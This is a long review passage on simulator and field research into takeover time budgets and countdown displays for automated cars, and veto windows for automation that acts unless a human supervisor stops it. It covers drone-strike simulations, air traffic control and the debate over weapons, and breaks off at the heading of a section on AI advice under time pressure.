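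Takeover times also tend to be right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the median driver takes 2.5 seconds and the logarithm of takeover time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then 2.8 seconds, but about 8% of drivers need more than five seconds and 2% need more than seven. A designer who assumed a symmetrical normal distribution with the same average and spread would expect only 0.3% to need more than seven.

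The example treats each driver's response time as fixed, although people can hurry when they have to. But it counts only the start of the response, and a driver who first touches the wheel as the time budget ends has not yet avoided the hazard.

Average response times also tend to omit drivers who never respond. In a separate experiment, Gomaa and colleagues gave 29 drivers seven seconds before a hazard and showed the warning icon, without a countdown, either in the driver's line of sight or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers missed 18 requests, 15 of them on the tablet. Among the requests they answered, responses were only 0.19 seconds slower with the tablet. When the researchers counted each miss as a seven-second response, the difference rose to 0.62 seconds. A driver who notices the warning late, or not at all, can use less of the seven seconds allowed in both conditions.

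### How long is long enough?

The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest giving drivers five to 15 seconds to take over. Experimenters have most often used seven, but two of the studies cast doubt on whether that is enough for drivers to understand the situation or for most drivers in real takeovers. Another found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. This is plausible because, under the braking formula, a car at 80 km/h needs a third less deceleration to stop than one at 120 km/h with the same time left.

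The recommendations also differ because researchers want different things from a takeover. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, judging by how the takeover felt. In another, the goal was a takeover that was efficient as well as safe, and ten seconds was considered acceptable.

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the time a driver needs, the driver overreacts or crashes. With a longer budget, the driver has time to look around and choose, and the outcome improves. Beyond some point, safety stops improving much because the driver has already done everything the extra time allows. The overall outcome then slowly gets worse, because a needlessly early request makes the takeover inefficient and can reduce alertness. Drivers who see no reason for the request may also take it for a false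 alarm and ignore it.

Liang and colleagues drew the curve from the general pattern in the literature and did not fit it to data, so it does not give a numerical value for the peak. They call for experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long to find where the peak lies and how it moves with the time a driver needs.

There is reasonable evidence for the rising side of the curve, including the smoother takeovers that Du and colleagues observed with seven seconds, but much less for the falling side. Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and their curve falls mainly because these decline while safety stays high. A curve based only on collisions might rise and then level off, unless false alarms turn out to be a serious problem. Fifteen seconds is not a proven upper limit, since none of the three experiments described above tested more than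 12 seconds or found that its longest budget made driving worse. Some older people's preference for 45 seconds also suggests that the peak, if there is one, comes much later for some drivers than for others.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers test dangerously short time budgets, but a simulated crash has no consequences. Gomaa and colleagues think their drivers still took the requests seriously, since they responded quickly. The researchers are more concerned that the drivers knew requests would come and that some could guess roughly when. In the experiment with 80 students, each drive lasted 15 to 20 minutes and included four requests, each after about 90 seconds of the memory task. A driver on a real motorway might watch a film for an hour before the first request. The BMW experiment came closer to this, with a single request after 14 minutes, though its drivers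 had practised beforehand.

In a simulator that doesn't move, drivers also cannot feel how violently the car is swerving and may steer more harshly than they would on a road. Gold and colleagues used a moving simulator, but they caution that even its accelerations may not match real ones. The drivers in the three experiments were young, with average ages of about 23, 25 and 28, so the results show little about how long the slowest members of the public would need.

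Takeover times were shorter in one large set of data from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The reviewers calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of the 2.72 seconds found across the literature. This does not show that ordinary drivers would respond faster on the road, because many of the manufacturers' drivers were probably testing the cars and watching for trouble, whereas experimenters deliberately distract people in simulators. A driver who has come to trust the car over months of uneventful journeys could easily be slower than either group.

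The comparisons between time budgets should carry over to the road better than the measured times. The braking formula applies to both real and simulated cars, so a driver who starts late in a short budget will have to brake harder in either. But a finding that simulator drivers needed 2.3 seconds is a weak basis for deciding how many seconds a production car should allow.

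## Simulator experiments on showing drivers the time left

Longer time budgets generally lead to smoother takeovers, but this doesn't establish whether drivers should see the time left. Few simulator experiments have changed only the display while keeping the budget the same, and many of the displays they tested run before the takeover request instead of after it.

A car can often calculate minutes in advance when it will hand over control at a motorway exit, so it can show the driver how much automated driving time is left. This advance display shows when the decision window will open, whereas a countdown during the window shows when it will close. The two may well affect people differently, because a driver with two minutes left can finish an email, while one with seven seconds left has to put the phone down.

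### Counting down to the request

Holländer and Pfleging (2018), in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, tested ways of showing drivers how soon a takeover request would come. The 24 participants were aged 21 to 64, and half were students. Each made three drives in a stationary simulator. The car drove itself along an empty motorway for about 90 seconds while the participant watched a video, corrected an email or chatted in a messenger app, on either a phone or a tablet beside the steering wheel. On one drive, the same screen showed a numeric countdown to the takeover request. On another, it showed a bar that shrank as the car approached that point, and on one it showed neither.

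The request was the same every time. While the car was travelling at 80 km/h, a message appeared in the driver's line of sight and 16 beeps, each slightly louder than the one before, sounded over ten seconds. The driver had to take control, leave the motorway at the exit and stop in a car park. Every driver responded in time, but missing the deadline would have had only a mild consequence, because the car would have passed the exit and carried on driving itself.

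Drivers first touched the steering or pedals after a median of 2.59 seconds (range 0.53 to 8.89). The type of display did not significantly affect these times.

However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting such an effect. After one drive, drivers knew that a request would come after about a minute and a half. Roughly two thirds of them had the drive without a display second or third, so they could have been half expecting the request even with nothing on the screen. The beeps also got audibly louder on all three drives, which gave drivers a crude countdown.

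### Did the displays improve driving?

Holländer and Pfleging conclude that a chance to prepare mentally "improves driving performance" and that leaving out the display makes it worse. They counted a drive as ideal if the driver reacted within ten seconds, steered or braked first instead of accelerating, stayed close to the ideal line and reached the exit at less than 80 km/h. Their chart shows ideal driving more often with either display than without one.

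The researchers' own statistical test does not support the claim. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the one observed. The result was *p* = 1, meaning that no other way of dividing the ideal drives among the three display conditions was more likely to arise by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that 59 of the 72 drives were ideal, with 20 for the bar, 20 for the countdown and 19 for no display. The test would give *p* = 1, but a chart would still show the drives without a display in last place.

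The result doesn't show that the displays were useless either. Even if a display raised the share of ideal drives from 70% to 90%, a large improvement, a comparison of 24 independent drives with 24 others would reach statistical significance less than half the time. In one of the four conditions, everybody reacted within ten seconds, so that condition couldn't be used to tell good drives from bad ones.

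### A bar or a number

The drivers' preferences were much clearer. Eighteen of the 24 liked the bar best, five the countdown and one neither. They also rated the bar as more usable than the countdown or no display, scoring it about five points higher than no display on a 100-point scale.

Four people said they could see the bar out of the corner of an eye, which helped them prepare. Four said they ignored the countdown completely because it was outside their focus of attention, and two called it "pressurizing". These comments fit the idea that watching a clock takes attention from something else. A driver has to look at a number to read it, but can roughly judge the time left from a shrinking bar without looking directly at it. The two complaints about pressure may mean that countdowns can make people feel rushed, but they came from an open interview, and the response times show no sign of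 rushing.

The comparison has a flaw, because the bar showed distance and the countdown showed time. This probably mattered little in the simulator, since at a steady speed a bar that tracks distance shrinks exactly as a bar that tracks time would. The two displays differed mostly in whether drivers saw a shape or a number.

On a real motorway, the time left before an exit can change suddenly with the traffic. If the exit is four kilometres away and the car is doing 120 km/h, a countdown shows two minutes. If traffic then slows to 40 km/h, the countdown has to jump to six minutes, while a distance display stays correct. But a driver who has only the distance display and wants to know whether there is time to finish an email has to work out the minutes from the distance and a speed that keeps changing.

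*Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Truck Driving* (Richardson, Flohr and Michel, 2018) studied how the amount and type of additional information affect drivers of automated trucks. According to a summary in *The Effects of a Predictive HMI and Different Transition Frequencies* (Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler, 2020), truck drivers watched a video on a central screen that also showed the remaining time, the remaining distance or neither. Both displays reduced workload and improved usability and acceptance compared with no display, and the experiment found no difference between time and distance on these measures. When asked afterwards, the drivers preferred distance. Richardson and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' professional background, so the preference may not carry over to commuters.

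Holländer and Pfleging recommend showing the remaining time as both a bar and a number, and seven of their drivers suggested adding the number to the bar. The combination is sensible because the driver can follow the bar without effort and check the number when needed. But their experiment didn't test the combination, so it provides no evidence that adding the number works better than the bar alone.

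### A countdown inside the window

*Bringing the Driver Back In-The-Loop* (Marx, Ebinger and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing a countdown during the takeover window. 41 people drove along a simulated country road, switching between manual and automated driving, and played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Each automated stretch ended at a broken-down vehicle in their lane, which they had to overtake. The car alerted every driver 15 seconds in advance, and each driver took over four times.

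Marx and colleagues divided the drivers into four groups with different dashboard displays:

- The first group saw no times.
- The second saw the seconds left during the 15-second window.
- The third saw the minutes of automated driving left, but this countdown stopped before the takeover.
- The fourth saw both, with the minutes changing to seconds as the takeover approached.

The displays that showed time used a number and a shrinking bar together, so the experiment cannot say which works better.

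The first two groups make an unusually clean comparison because they had the same window and alert, and only one had a countdown. Marx and colleagues found no significant differences among the four groups in reaction time, manoeuvre duration, steering, vehicle handling or speed variation.

With about ten people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect. A comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and that chance falls quickly for smaller differences. If the standard deviation of reaction times between people were one second, a countdown could speed drivers up or slow them down by most of a second and the experiment could fail to detect it.

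The situation was also easy, with a single stationary vehicle and little oncoming traffic, and Marx and colleagues say that the takeovers took only a few seconds. Drivers therefore had most of the 15 seconds to spare. If a countdown lets people use more of the window, it should help mainly when they need nearly all of it, so this experiment hardly tested that theory. It was a fairer test of whether a countdown makes people rush, since drivers had plenty of spare time, and again no difference appeared.

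The display did affect where drivers looked. During the first takeover, people who saw both times spent less of their time looking at the road than the other groups did, but by the last takeover they spent more. Marx and colleagues suggest that the display distracted people slightly until they learned to use it efficiently. If so, drivers whose cars rarely request a takeover might find the display distracting for months before they benefit from it.

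This explanation may be wrong, because the group that saw both times and the group that saw only the seconds had essentially the same information during the 15-second window, yet only the group with both times showed the change. Marx and colleagues suggest that a continuous countdown from the automated stretch into the takeover helped drivers prepare. The difference could also be due to chance, since the eye-tracking results are based on only eight or nine drivers per group. Looking at the road more did not lead to measurably better driving.

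The drivers also preferred the displays that included automated driving time. They rated both the combined display and the display of automated driving time as highly useful. They rated the display of seconds alone as moderately useful, significantly lower than the combined display. People seem to value knowing how long they can go on with something else more than knowing exactly how many seconds they have to stop doing it.

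### Requests that come in steps

A staged request gives notice in steps, such as information, warning and command. A driver who knows the steps can tell roughly how much time is left without seeing a number. The final step can work like the "herald" in the theory of deadlines, a signal that lets a person stop keeping track of time until it sounds.

In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues tested a 20-second staged request on 17 drivers. The drivers read a magazine, expecting questions about it later, while the simulated car travelled at 130 km/h towards temporary yellow lane markings that its automation could not follow reliably. A display in the driver's line of sight first announced the problem. After seven seconds, it showed a request to take over and a countdown circle. Seven seconds later,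 the driver received three tones and an urgent request, with six seconds left. Each driver went through this twice, once with warning tones only and once with a voice as well. The voice said at the start that the lane ahead was unclear and asked the driver to take over soon.

With or without the voice, only three of the 17 drivers waited until the urgent request to put their hands on the wheel. On average, drivers put their hands on the wheel after 5.7 seconds with the voice and 7.8 seconds without it, and they switched the automation off after 8.3 and 9.9 seconds. The difference in switch-off times was not statistically significant.

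Forster and colleagues call the early responses surprising, since the countdown showed that time remained. They are less surprising in terms of sequential sampling, because waiting gives a driver who has understood the message a little more time to read the magazine but no useful information.

The experiment doesn't establish that the circular countdown caused these early responses. With the voice, eight drivers already had their hands on the wheel before the circle appeared. All the drivers also saw the same display, so we can't tell whether they would have acted sooner or later without it. The results do show that a visible countdown with time to spare does not make most people wait until the end.

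The voice made a clear difference only for drivers who heard the tones alone on their first drive. Those who started with the voice were about as quick without it on their second drive. This would be expected if the voice and practice each saved some time. Drivers who heard the voice second would gain from both, while for those who heard it first, practice would make up for losing the voice.

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compares a staged takeover request with a single one in a simulator experiment where 32 people took over at motorway exits. The staged request gave information, then a warning, then a command, using speech, moving graphics or both. With the staged request, drivers looked at the road and took over faster, spent less time preparing and were better prepared to perceive and understand what was happening.

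The gains were largest among women and among drivers who did not start to respond until the command. The second finding makes sense because a driver who waits for the command has already had two reminders and can do some of the thinking before acting. With a single request, the same driver gets no earlier reminders. But these drivers chose to wait, so they may differ from the others in age, experience or confidence, any of which could affect how much a staged request helps.

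A staged request gives drivers more notice and more information than a single one, and either could produce the whole benefit, so the result does not isolate the effect of showing the time left.

Over the longer run, drivers who ignore the information and the warning without anything bad happening may also learn to treat the command as the real request. They would then lose the benefit of the extra notice, and their true time budget would be only the time from the command to the limit. In the experiment by Forster and colleagues, the urgent stage lasted six seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about 217 metres. Their drivers received the request only twice, too few times to form such a habit.

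### Putting the phone down

The best argument for an advance display is that it helps drivers plan what they do while the car drives. In a survey cited by Hecht and colleagues, people wanted on average ten minutes of automated driving to use a smartphone and 76 minutes to sleep. Well before any takeover request, a driver who knows that only five minutes remain can decide to leave a film for later.

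Drivers seem to use the information this way. Hecht and colleagues describe an experiment by Wandtner and others (2018) in which drivers could accept or refuse texting tasks, with a reward on offer. Some drivers saw the distance to the next takeover and an overview of the automated sections of the route. They refused more tasks shortly before a takeover than drivers without this information, but they took over no better. One explanation is that drivers who were still texting when the request came could drop the task quickly enough for it not to matter. A task harder to put aside, such as eating a meal or working on a laptop, might give a different result.

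Drivers can take longer to finish the other task than to take over. In the magazine experiment, drivers had both hands free after 6.1 seconds on average with the voice and 9.1 seconds without it. One driver without the voice switched the automation off while still holding the magazine, which the usual measure of takeover time counts as a response. That driver was not ready to drive until much later, because both hands were not free until 25.3 seconds after the announcement.

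If a countdown ends when the driver presses a button, a driver who finds it stressful could press the button to make it stop and only then put the magazine away. None of these experiments tested whether drivers do this, but an experiment that measured only the button press would record it as a faster takeover.

Some designers have tried to make sure that drivers know what is happening on the road before they take control. Politis, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control*, tested spoken dialogues for this purpose on people of a wide range of ages. In one version, the car asked the driver questions about the drive. In others, the driver had to repeat information aloud, and one of these also used visual and tactile cues. The study compared these dialogues with a countdown that gave no further information.

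Drivers accepted the countdown best, then the questions, and liked repeating information least. They may have preferred the countdown because it was the shortest and simplest way to get control, not because it showed the time left, so a plain tone might have done just as well. Their preference also doesn't show that the countdown was safer. The dialogues were meant to make drivers pay attention to the road, which takes effort, and drivers may have disliked them even if they helped.

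### Workload and trust

Findings on workload are mixed. The truck drivers reported less workload when a display showed the remaining time or distance, and the drivers at motorway exits reported less workload with a staged request. Holländer and Pfleging found similar workload scores with the bar, the countdown and no display.

Hecht and colleagues also found no benefit, in an experiment whose design seemed to favour the display. Thirty-three people made three 15-minute drives through a simulated city, one with no takeover requests, one with four and one with ten. They could read, chat, use their phones or do anything else they liked. For 18 of them, the instrument panel showed the remaining automated time in coarse steps, from "more than seven minutes" down to "more than 30 seconds". These drivers also heard warning tones 28, 14 and 7 seconds before the limit. The other 15 had no display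 and heard only the seven-second tone.

More frequent requests clearly raised workload and made the system less acceptable to drivers. The display had no detectable effect on workload, acceptance or trust. It came with 21 extra seconds of notice, so any benefit could have been due to the notice instead. Neither produced a visible benefit, unless the additional tones were annoying enough to cancel one out. Knowing that an interruption is coming may not make it much less disruptive.

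The position of the display may explain part of the disagreement. Hecht and colleagues point out that earlier experiments put it on or near the screen drivers were already using. Their own display was behind the steering wheel, so a driver reading a magazine had to look up to see it. In a dissertation on using travel time in automated cars, *User-Centered Development of Interaction Concepts for a Comfortable and Safe Use*, Hecht (2023) later tried a strip of lights along the bottom of the windscreen, where drivers could notice the remaining time whatever they were doing. Drivers rated the idea positively in two simulator studies, but these ratings don't measure whether they took over better.

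A single workload score may also hide the effect that matters most for countdowns, because a display could make a takeover feel less confusing but more hurried, and the two changes could cancel out in the total. *Takeover Directly or Gradually?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared one-stage with two-stage requests and had drivers rate the cognitive, physical and time demands separately, which is more useful. The time rating comes closest to measuring time pressure, and experiments on countdowns should report it on its own.

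Trust rose with the staged request at motorway exits but not with the display in the city. These results need not conflict, because the staged request showed drivers what to do and when, while the city display gave only a rough estimate of the time. Trust may also depend on whether the estimate turns out to be right. In a simulator the countdown can be exact because the experimenter decides when the request will come, but a real car has to predict this from traffic, weather and road information that can change during the journey. If the display shows ten minutes and the request comes after four, drivers may stop planning around the display.

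One remedy is to show drivers how reliable the estimate of the time left is. Hecht tested this with the signal-strength icon from mobile phones, using more bars for a more reliable estimate, but drivers found it too complicated. A simpler remedy is to show the time only when the car can predict it well, as it usually can for a planned exit. Drivers would then have no countdown in sudden takeovers, when they have the least time to prepare.

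## Experiments on automation that acts unless it is stopped

Unlike a driver facing a takeover request, a person who agrees with the automation's plan has no reason to respond during a veto window. Response times are therefore a poor measure of how well a veto window works. A better measure is whether people stop bad plans and let good ones through.

### Too early or too late

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), explored what the controllers' job would be like by giving experienced staff an imagined incident in such a system. Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot studied a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio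 and altitude reporting failed. The group had to decide what, if anything, to do about the other traffic.

One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controller with messages, and taking over only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed. The group did not agree on any of these options, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

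Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early does not know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many of them with little evidence. A controller who waits has better evidence, but by then only detailed orders to a few aircraft may help, and there is little time to give them. Experience may not solve the problem. After a close call a controller will probably step in sooner, but intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so the controller may gradually return to waiting.

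An automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, because somebody has to choose its threshold. Dekker and Woods argue that the chosen threshold typically makes the alarm sound too early or too late. They prefer automation that continuously shows how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can look into a difficulty before having to take over.

The study shows how the dilemma arises but not how often controllers would get it wrong. Six people worked through a still picture with no hard time limit, but Dekker and Woods found the same trade-offs in other sessions, which included incidents such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

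Automation with a veto window announces what it will do and when, and a veto in the last second stops the action as completely as one in the first. The supervisor can therefore wait for more evidence with little disadvantage until the window is about to close, whereas a traffic conflict gets harder to resolve as the aircraft converge. But the supervisor may still have to work out what should happen instead of the vetoed action, and a late veto leaves less time for that.

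### Four aircraft and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a veto window in a simulated air strike. Twelve people, nine of them from the US military or its officer training programme, each supervised four unmanned aircraft that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when new threats or targets appeared, orders changed or an aircraft failed. Each operator did one session with seven changes of plan and one with 13. Two of the researchers analysed the same experiment again in a later paper.

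The researchers compared four versions of the display, with three operators using each:

- The manual version listed the times for each aircraft in a table, and the operator armed and fired the weapons.
- The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which strikes to postpone.
- The super active version had the plain timeline, and the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it.

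The last version was management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a box appeared beside the aircraft's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. It showed the target's name and a countdown, and the operator could use it to veto the action. Because a weapon had to be armed before it could fire, the operator had two chances to prevent each strike. If the computer armed the weapon as soon as the 10-second arming period opened, the first box could appear 40 seconds before the shot.

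Management by exception did best on several measures. In the busier session, operators using it scored higher than those using the active version (*p* = 0.032), but not measurably higher than those using the other two. Their aircraft also spent the least time stuck or off the plan while waiting for attention, though the evidence for this difference was stronger against the manual version (*p* = 0.022) than against the active and passive ones (*p* = 0.053 and 0.078). The researchers rated these operators as better at understanding what was happening, but no better at anticipating what would happen next.

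Even with the automation, they had little attention to spare. They answered text messages about as slowly as the manual operators, who fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer carry out the actions have to work harder to keep track of them.

### The wrong strikes

During each session, new orders removed some targets from the list, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft struck them. The report's summary calls these targets "friendly", though in the simulation they had only been dropped from the orders. Operators let seven of these strikes happen in the busier sessions, out of nominally 36 chances (about 19%), and one in the quieter sessions, out of nominally 24 (about 4%).

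The link with the veto window is much weaker. Operators using management by exception made more wrong strikes than those with the passive and active versions, but manual operators made the most, and the differences among the four versions were far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.878). If eight errors were distributed at random among four groups, the split would be at least as uneven as 4, 2, 1 and 1 over half the time.

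Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suggest that the operators became complacent and let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. This may be right, but the number of errors doesn't show it, because the manual operators had no automated firing to trust and did worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual operators made errors because there was usually little time between an order to cancel a strike and the strike itself. Operators with a veto could face the same problem. If the order to cancel arrives ten seconds before the shot, they have only the last ten seconds of a 30-second window to act on it.

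Whether management by exception did best also depends on how the researchers scored mistakes. They deducted 45 points for a wrong strike, the value of an average target, so hitting a wrong target counted the same as missing a correct one. Most people would consider the wrong strike far worse. Cummings and Mitchell accept that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons despite its better overall performance, but think it may suit lower-risk work such as reconnaissance.

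Operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used a veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes. Timing may also have contributed, because an operator who read the order a minute or more before the strike had no box to use yet. If so, the veto window served mainly as a last chance to stop an arming or firing that the operator had not already cancelled.

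### Would asking first work better?

The alternative to management by exception is management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the person approves. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control, using up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in that experiment, but a follow-up found no difference.

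Cummings and Mitchell regard their active version as the closest equivalent to consent, and it produced the worst scores in the busier session. But it was a poor test of consent, because the computer only suggested which strikes to postpone and the operators still did all the arming and firing. They scored badly because the highlighted busy periods led them to rearrange the whole schedule and neglect what the aircraft were doing at that moment.

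Operators had to request a delay to move a strike. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, but one made just before the deadline had no chance. They often kept asking until the last possible moment instead of giving up on the target. A nearby deadline can make people settle for less, but it can also keep them working on something they should have abandoned.

People who must consent to a plan can still approve it without noticing what is wrong with it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. Sometimes the instruction included incompatible goals, and sometimes the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately.

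The pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction. A pilot can compare two goals by reading the instruction, but to find a fault in its execution, the pilot probably has to predict what the automation will do.

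Asking first makes a difference when a person might not finish checking a plan in time. Let *f* be the probability that the person finishes checking a bad plan in time, and *d* the probability that a finished check reveals the fault. In a veto window, the plan goes ahead unless the person finishes the check and finds the fault, so the probability is 1 − *fd*. Under consent, if the person approves only plans they have finished checking, it is *f*(1 − *d*). With *f* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.7, the bad plan goes ahead 44% of the time in a veto window and 24% of the time under consent.

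But a hurried person may approve plans without finishing the check. If they always do, the probability under consent also rises to 1 − *fd*, and the advantage disappears. Consent therefore protects people only when they are willing to leave a request unanswered, and it does not catch faults that they would miss even with a full check. It also delays good plans when the person does not finish in time.

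### Two proposals at once

A veto window that is long enough for one decision may be too short when decisions overlap. For example, if each proposal has a 30-second window and takes 20 seconds to review, an operator who receives two at once would finish the first review after 20 seconds and the second after 40. The second proposal would take effect ten seconds before its review ended.

Overlaps are common even when the operator seems to have plenty of free time. If proposals arrive at random, once a minute on average, the operator spends only a third of the time reviewing. Queueing theory gives the share that take effect before their review ends. If the operator reviews every proposal in full and in order of arrival, that share is

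1 − (1 − *λr*)e^(*λ*(*w* − *r*)),

where *λ* is the average number of proposals per second, *r* the review time and *w* the window length. (This form holds when the window is at least as long as one review but shorter than two.) It gives the following results for 20-second reviews and 30-second windows:

| Average time between proposals | Share of time spent reviewing | Share of proposals that take effect before the review ends |
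|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 17% | 9% |
| 60 s | 33% | 21% |
| 30 s | 67% | 53% |

The problem arises because proposals arrive in bunches. If they arrived exactly 30 seconds apart, the operator could review every one in time. Automation that can delay its own actions could therefore space out its proposals, or open each window only after the operator has dealt with the previous proposal. Longer windows also help. With one proposal a minute on average, a 60-second window cuts the share from 21% to about 1%.

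Real operators are less mechanical. They can spend 15 seconds on each proposal instead of 20, with some loss of accuracy, or they can ignore some of the work. Cummings and Mitchell compare two overloaded operators in the busier session of the strike experiment. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets, while the other tried to manage all four at once and missed six. Two people are too few to show which approach is better, but concentrating on part of the work is sensible under overload if the rest can safely wait. In a veto window it can't, because any proposal the operator neglects goes ahead.

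### Letting people set the pace

A system could also let operators control how often proposals arrive. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, tried this with 29 people who supervised a team of simulated unmanned vehicles searching for targets. An automated planner regularly produced new plans, and a sound and a green button prompted the operator to look at them. Each operator did three 15-minute sessions, one starting with prompts every 30 seconds, one with prompts every 45 seconds and one with prompts every 120 seconds. Operators could use a dial to choose any interval up to six minutes, or switch the prompts off.

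Operators used the dial in 62% of sessions, but the starting value strongly influenced their settings. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and 93 when they started at 120. They did worst after starting at 30 seconds, finding the fewest targets and tracking them for the least time. Yet the starting value had no detectable effect on how often, on average, they looked at new plans. Perhaps the prompts themselves interrupted the search, even when operators ignored them.

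The operators were busy for about the same share of the time regardless of the starting interval. In an earlier experiment with fixed intervals, more frequent prompts had raised workload, so Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people manage their workload. The conclusion is plausible, though it relies on comparing two separate experiments. The dial did not improve performance overall.

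This was management by consent, and the vehicles continued with the last approved plan if the operator ignored a new one, so an operator could reduce how often prompts appeared without much danger. The same control would be riskier with a veto window, because reducing the prompts would let more actions go ahead unseen unless the control also slowed the actions.

### The missing test of the countdown

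None of these experiments isolates the effect of a countdown. In the MIT strike simulation, every operator with a veto window also had a timer, and the window was never longer than 30 seconds. The timeline would have shown roughly when each strike was due even without the timer. Clare and colleagues varied how often people received prompts, and Ruff and colleagues compared levels of automation and the fidelity of a decision aid. Olson and Sarter studied consent, which has no veto window to count down.

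A proper test would hide the timer from half the operators and also remove any timeline that gives the same information. It would need to count the good plans that people stopped as well as the bad plans they let through. If a countdown makes people nervous, they may veto more good and bad plans alike, which would look like an improvement if the experiment counted only the bad ones.

The test should also include overlapping windows, where a countdown could show the operator which proposal to review first. Suppose one proposal has 60 seconds left, another has 30, and each takes 20 seconds to review. An operator who starts with the 60-second proposal will finish the other one 10 seconds too late, but one who starts with the 30-second proposal will finish both in time. Timers would not help if two 30-second windows opened together, because neither order leaves time for both reviews.

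### The dispute over weapons

Sharkey considers veto windows unacceptable for weapons because they leave no time for deliberation. In this view, people who must decide quickly fall back on fast, automatic thinking, so they settle ambiguities too soon, accept the computer's suggestions and overlook evidence that is not in front of them. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter and miss that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. If the operator is still unsure when time runs out, the attack goes ahead. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians.

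Sharkey's example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Sharkey also cites less direct support from an experiment by Cummings on an interface for Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The result is evidence of overreliance when operators must approve recommendations, an arrangement Sharkey also considers unacceptable for weapons. To show that a short veto time makes overreliance worse, an experiment would have to compare short and long windows and include some wrong targets, but the MIT experiment used only one window length.

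Defenders of veto windows can reply that some defensive weapons have to fire before anyone has time to consent. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship, travelling at 700 metres per second, arrives in about 21 seconds. If the crew must approve the shot and are still undecided when the time runs out, the missile hits the ship. Firing by default causes less expected harm when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, where *p* is the probability that the target is a real threat, *L* is the harm if nobody fires at a real threat, and *H* is the harm of hitting something innocent. If hitting an airliner would be twice as bad as losing the ship, *p* has to be more than two thirds.

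This is a good argument for automatic defence against incoming missiles, but it doesn't apply to attacks that could wait. Sharkey's example also still counts against it, because Patriot is a defensive system and it shot down friendly aircraft. And when only 21 seconds are available, a veto window may offer little control, because an operator who needs 20 seconds to check a target can check only one.

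It may be better to ask for consent earlier. A commander could make sure that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be in a limited area, then switch on the automatic mode there for a limited time. The commander could take several minutes to decide, and the crew could still use the veto if an unexpected aircraft appeared.

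## Experiments on AI advice under a timer

Sharkey's claim that hurried people accept whatever the computer suggests is easier to test in the laboratory than on the battlefield. In the usual experiment, people judge a series of cases, such as medical images or logic puzzles, with an AI's recommendation on the screen. Either each person has a time limit on only some cases, or only half of the people have a time limit. Some of the recommendations are wrong, either because the AI makes real mistakes or because the experimenters planted them. The experimenters record how often people are right, how long they take and how often they follow wrong advice.

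Researchers measure reliance on AI advice in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of wrong recommendations that a person agrees with, but it overstates the AI's influence because the person might have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only the cases that a person got right alone and then got wrong after seeing bad advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. The same data can show increased reliance by one measure and no change by another.

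### Alien patients and two timers

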